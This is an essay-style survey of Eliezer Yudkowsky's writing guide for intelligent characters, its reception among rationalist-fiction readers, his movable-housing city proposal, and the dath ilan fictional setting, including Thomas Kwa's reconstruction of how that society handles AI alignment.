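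Finally, the blogger accuses Yudkowsky of claiming that only *The World of Null-A* had done this before HPMOR, and of overlooking anime. *Spiral* and *Umineko* both feature battles of wits between highly rational opponents, which the blogger considers a common pattern in Japan.

The accusation misdescribes the 2009 post. Yudkowsky also named *David's Sling*, said that his list covered only the science fiction and fantasy he remembered, and asked readers what he had missed. The post drew 193 comments, many of them suggestions. He also listed several works that conveyed the experience of reasoning without meeting the full standard, including Greg Egan's *Distress* and part of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The blogger is right, though, that clever opponents and fair rules were well established elsewhere. Yudkowsky had found very few heroes with a learnable technique that the book explains, and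 a battle of wits doesn't have to include such a hero.

### Readers and writers

The immediate response on LessWrong was small. katydee's link post received 21 points and one comment. Vaniver (2016) linked to the series again on September 28, 2016, in *Yudkowsky's Guide to Writing Intelligent Characters*. That post received 18 points and one comment, which recommended the horror film *Oculus* as meeting many of the guidelines. Neither post led to a discussion of the advice.

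The guide lasted better as a reference. LessWrong's *Fiction* page, last edited in November 2021, calls it a "short online book" and credits Yudkowsky with helping to start the genre. The page defines rationalist fiction as stories whose characters solve problems by thinking, and in which the reader can work out the answer first. In 2009, Yudkowsky had instead asked for techniques that readers could learn and use. Both use Sherlock Holmes as a contrast.

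The sidebar of r/rational, a Reddit forum for rational fiction with about 26,000 subscribers at one count, recommends the guide to "aspiring authors or connoisseurs". The forum's criteria for the genre overlap heavily with Yudkowsky's rules. They include clear reasons for characters' decisions, intelligent solutions to problems, a world with consistent rules, and a preference for realistic behavior over literary convention. The forum calls such stories "rational" and reserves "rationalist" for the subset that focuses on how characters think or try to think better, which is roughly what level 3 covers.

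The forum's criteria don't include conflicts of good against good. The nearest equivalent is the advice in TV Tropes' *Write the Next "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality"* to give every character at least decent arguments. r/rational's readers are fond of "munchkinry", which means exploiting a fictional world's rules in ways nobody intended. One user complained that heroes who do this tend to be reckless killers who want only to become the strongest. Such a hero might not reach level 1 by the guide's standard, even after solving every puzzle.

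The guide's own influence on the genre is harder to judge, because many of its ideas were already circulating through HPMOR and the 2009 post. Fanlore's *Rational Fic* traces the genre from that post through HPMOR to works by other writers, such as Alicorn's *Luminosity*, a retelling of *Twilight* that LessWrong users were discussing by August 2010. The guide therefore described a practice that others had already taken up. Fanlore also records a complaint that the genre's definition is too broad, since all good stories need plausible characters and consistent worlds. Yudkowsky's account of level 1 supports this complaint, because he presents it as a requirement for any believable character, and only level 3 clearly sets rationalist fiction apart.

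Wildbow, who wrote the web serial *Worm*, reportedly saw the guide and replied, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural." The quote is secondhand, from the only comment on katydee's post, and the commenter added that everyone else could use Yudkowsky's guide. Earlier, a commenter on *How to Write Deep Characters*, Yudkowsky's 2013 LessWrong post, wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to have built a theory out of something he did more or less by intuition, so part of the skill might be missing from his explanation. Another reader of that post, who had stumbled on the same technique by accident, found the explanation very helpful.

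## Later fiction, reposts and surviving copies

Yudkowsky also published his own fiction on the Tumblr, but "Masculine Mongoose" is the only short story there whose title is recorded. Its date, plot and central idea are undocumented, and there is no known copy elsewhere. LessWrong's page on Yudkowsky lists it only as an example, so there were probably others.

The list of fiction on Yudkowsky's personal website had fifteen entries in December 2025, and the story wasn't one of them. The list also leaves out everything set in dath ilan, including some of his longest work, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that he disowned the story.

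### A city of movable houses

One of dath ilan's features appears in Yudkowsky's (2016) nonfiction essay *Movable Housing for Scalable Cities*, posted on Steemit, a blogging site that runs on a blockchain. The essay answered a request from the startup investor Y Combinator for ideas about designing new cities.

The essay starts with the problem that each person who moves to San Francisco or London makes traffic and housing slightly worse for everyone already there. A new city could be planned better, but companies and workers want to be near each other, so nobody wants to move first. Cheap housing won't solve this by itself, because the founders who choose a company's location can usually afford high rents. Yudkowsky therefore thought a new city had to appeal to founders first, even though most of the benefit would go to people like schoolteachers.

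He proposed houses that a vehicle could lift off one standard foundation and set down on another. People could then choose a house and a location separately. Large manufacturers could compete to improve houses as they do cars, and groups of friends could rent neighboring foundations. The city would also need driverless cars that never stopped at traffic lights. If a trip took two minutes at each end and covered a mile a minute in between, a resident could travel 6 miles in 10 minutes or 20 miles in 24 minutes. The 10-minute trip would put about 113 square miles within reach.

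Yudkowsky paid $2,500 a month for a two-bedroom apartment in Berkeley and thought most of that was rent for the land. Economists have long favored taxing land because a tax can't discourage anyone from producing it. If houses could be moved off their foundations, the rent on the foundations could pay for public services, and residents would no longer pay both a landlord and a tax collector.

He also wanted people to be able to leave. If a city makes its residents richer but they can't easily go elsewhere, a government or patent holder can keep charging them more until the gain is gone. He argued that it matters whether bad treatment drives away 20% of the victims or 2%.

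However, movable houses don't create more land in the places where everyone wants to live, so rents there would still be high unless the cars made distant places nearly as convenient. The threat to leave works only if another city has foundations that fit. Yudkowsky acknowledged some of the difficulties, such as finding enough empty foundations together for a group of friends, and expected the first policies for this to work badly. He thought it nearly certain that nobody would build such a city, and called the essay "more of a wistful sigh" than a prediction. He expected advanced AI to transform the world first, whether the outcome was good or bad.

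The idea of movable homes had probably already appeared in the confession. LessWrong's page on dath ilan lists them among the society's features, and a LessWrong reader recalled in 2021 that Yudkowsky had first published the idea in a post about dath ilan. The confession is the only known post that fits that description, though its two surviving paragraphs don't mention housing. The essay presents the proposal without the fictional setting.

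### From one joke to a million words

On April 1, 2021, Yudkowsky again posed as someone from dath ilan and took questions on Facebook. With Yudkowsky's permission, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, published the exchange on that site as "I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA", leaving out repeated questions and unproductive threads.

When someone asked what dath ilan's biggest problem was, Yudkowsky repeated the confession's inference that its leaders were worried about artificial general intelligence. He added that his schooling there had prepared him to reason about it as soon as someone raised the possibility. Ordinary education covered orthogonality, the view he had defended at Edge that a mind's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. It also covered Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of hard optimization to find the places where a measure of success departs from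 what people want. Teachers said these lessons were about hypothetical aliens and economic failures.

Most of the later detail comes from glowfic, collaborative fiction that two or more authors write as alternating posts. Yudkowsky writes it under the name Iarwain. He wrote *but hurting people is wrong* with Alicorn, and according to Glowfic Wiki it is the only such story set partly inside dath ilan. He wrote *Planecrash*, also known as *Project Lawful*, with lintamande. In it, a dath ilani man named Keltham ends up in a fantasy world with gods and much worse institutions. Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that it had passed a million words. He also published a short story connected with the setting, "Lies Told To Children", which GreaterWrong dates to April 14, 2022. Other people have written dath ilan stories too, including Swimmer963, who sent a dath ilani character named Merrin into the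 world of *Atlas Shrugged*.

The setting changed in the glowfic, where dath ilan has hidden its past, storing away all its old books and closing its old cities for reasons that ordinary people don't know. This was useful to Yudkowsky because his characters keep arriving in badly run worlds, and if they had studied history they would already know how such places work. Without that knowledge, intelligent characters can be surprised and make mistakes. His guide similarly advises changing the circumstances when a sensible character would spoil the plot.

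The later stories also have a group called the Keepers, who are trained in rationality much more rigorously than other people. They handle infohazards (information that can do harm when people learn it) and act as a check on the world government. When dath ilan's equivalent of the physicist Leo Szilard thought of nuclear weapons, she went to the Keepers before telling the government. The Keepers have a similar role to the shadarak in the confession, but much more power over what everyone else may know.

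Some things that were absent from dath ilan in earlier versions became secrets in later ones. In the early glowfic, nobody there had heard of sadomasochism as a practice, but later the authorities treat the idea as an infohazard. The confession's narrator had only guessed that his society kept secrets, but by *Planecrash* much of the setting depended on them.

### Thomas Kwa's reconstruction

In 2022, Thomas Kwa collected many of these secrets in a LessWrong post, "How dath ilan coordinates around solving alignment". The post is mostly quotations from the confession, the 2021 answers and the glowfic, which suggest how the society deals with dangerous AI.

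The most important passage describes events a few generations before the main stories. The highest Keeper meets secretly with the nine Legislators, and they then call a closed emergency session of the 324 Representatives. The Keeper tells them that the universe has turned out to be more dangerous than anyone had hoped. Work on several major technologies must slow or stop, which will require far more electronic surveillance. About a fifth of the world's smartest people should appear to burn out or retire, then work in secret on a new project. She could explain why, but doing so now would add to the risk.

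The quoted passage doesn't explicitly mention AI. Much of the support for Kwa's interpretation comes from the confession and the 2021 answers. The glowfic adds further clues, since the Keepers have opposed teaching average children more computer science, and Keltham can't recall hearing any of the obvious speculation about superhumanly powerful agents. He wonders whether dath ilan hid its history to stop people from learning about gods.

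The versions are not entirely consistent. In the confession, computing stalled only about ten years before the narrator left, but the emergency session took place generations earlier. Glowfic Wiki warns that details from the early stories may no longer hold, so Kwa's account is best read as a plausible combination of several drafts.

One of the glowfic passages also describes a risk of the arrangement. The Keepers sometimes bet against a proposal in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. On computer science, they bet that people would later vote that the extra teaching had been a mistake, and gave no further reason. The character who describes this trusts them, but notices that corrupt Keepers could steer the whole society in the same way. The public would have little chance of telling good Keepers from corrupt ones, because it can't know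 the reasons for their policies.

### What the 97% refers to

In the glowfic, dath ilan freezes almost everyone at death in the hope of reviving them later, and only about a hundred people a year "die for real". Kwa's post also includes a character's report that prediction markets in which Keepers may trade give a 97% chance that the preserved people will come back. The character explains this confidence as making thirty such predictions and getting only one wrong.

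In the story, 97% is the probability that everything needed for revival goes right, including the technology, the survival of civilization and the safety of the bodies until then. According to a note in Kwa's post, Yudkowsky confirmed that the passage means he thinks dath ilan would solve alignment in 97% of worlds.

The two probabilities are related, because an AI that killed everyone would also end any hope of revival, but they need not be equal. If dath ilan must solve alignment before it can revive anyone, and then succeeds in reviving people 99% of the time, a 97% chance of revival requires about a 98% chance of solving alignment, since 0.98 × 0.99 is roughly 0.97. If dath ilan could revive people without ever building a superhuman AI, the chance of solving alignment could be lower than 97%. Someone who treats the two numbers as the same is assuming that alignment is almost the only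 serious obstacle to revival.

The figure is also an author's judgment about a society he designed to be unusually good at such problems. It is not an estimate for Earth, and it is not based on experience with real AI systems.

### Would such a society work?

Some readers of the 2021 answers enjoyed the detail and found a well-run world encouraging. Others had doubts, including one who thought dath ilan seemed less like a world of economists than one where everyone agreed with Yudkowsky. That is partly its premise. GreaterWrong's *Medianworld* describes dath ilan as Yudkowsky's medianworld, meaning what Earth would be like if he were average and everyone else's personality varied around his. People there would still disagree, but many of the tastes and opinions that make him unusual here would be common.

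Another reader complained that Yudkowsky kept answering difficult questions by saying that dath ilan was good at economics or coordination, without explaining how its institutions worked. The reader would have preferred him to admit that he didn't know. Someone replied that it is much easier to describe what a good system achieves than to design one. Under a sensible-sounding plan to replace juries with expert detectives, for example, the detectives could become confident in bad methods if they never learned which verdicts were wrong. This explains why Yudkowsky might not have the answers, but it also supports the complaint, because an average citizen of dath ilan could naturally have said that he didn't know.

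Readers also disagreed about whether intelligence would help. One argued that cleverer staff at the US Food and Drug Administration would find more faults in applications for new drugs, but cleverer companies would hide faults better, so patients might be no better off. The reply was that an intelligent public would understand how the system failed and stop supporting it. That might help when a bad policy survives because voters misunderstand it. It is less convincing when everyone understands the problem but still loses by acting alone, as with overfishing, so dath ilan also needs ways to hold people to their agreements.

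A further objection was that social norms against pornography and against unhappy people having children could not last without violence. The critic who raised it added that people who ignored the second norm would have more descendants than people who obeyed it. A defender answered that culture can be powerful, and cited Muslim countries that had largely prevented pornography before the internet. Someone else suspected that those countries had only hidden it. The defender agreed that enforcing such norms ethically would be hard.

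Yudkowsky said that respectable fantasy novels in dath ilan avoid worlds more attractive than the real one, and usually give the hero a disadvantage and "some awful place" to reform. One reader noticed that this fairly described Yudkowsky's own supposed arrival on Earth. A reader who loved highly idealized art expected to be miserable in dath ilan. Another replied that such art would still exist there, but there would be much less of it, made by better artists.

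### What remains of the Tumblr posts

It is unclear whether the original Tumblr addresses still work in 2026, or whether a public web archive holds complete copies. Away from Tumblr, the main works survive to very different degrees:

| Work | What exists elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The confession | Two paragraphs in Kwa's post, plus summaries on wikis |
| The guide | Long quotations from two parts, a paraphrase of five rules, and links |
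| "Masculine Mongoose" | The title and a two-word description |
| The movable housing essay | The full text on Steemit |
| The 2021 questions and answers | An edited version on LessWrong |

The 2014 and 2016 posts by katydee and Vaniver link to the guide but don't quote it. Both links go to the blog's main page for writing advice. "True Moral Conflicts" had its own page, so an archived copy of the main page might not include the whole guide.

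The quotations from the confession are a skewed sample, because Kwa chose them for a post about AI. In the first, the narrator says he is completing "the circle which began with my arrival", and he later mentions "other aspects" of dath ilan's civilization that he hasn't tried to bring to Earth. The missing text probably had more about everyday life there, and AI may have been a fairly small part of the post.

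The Steemit essay and the 2021 answers are complete enough to read on their own, but neither can replace the confession. Yudkowsky wrote the essay for Y Combinator and the answers seven years after the original joke. The glowfic is newer still and contradicts some of the early details.

On his website, Yudkowsky lets anyone use the characters and settings of his original online fiction in new work, even for profit, if they acknowledge the source and "the writing is your own". Those terms allow someone to write a new story about dath ilan, but they don't give permission to republish the text of the confession or "Masculine Mongoose".
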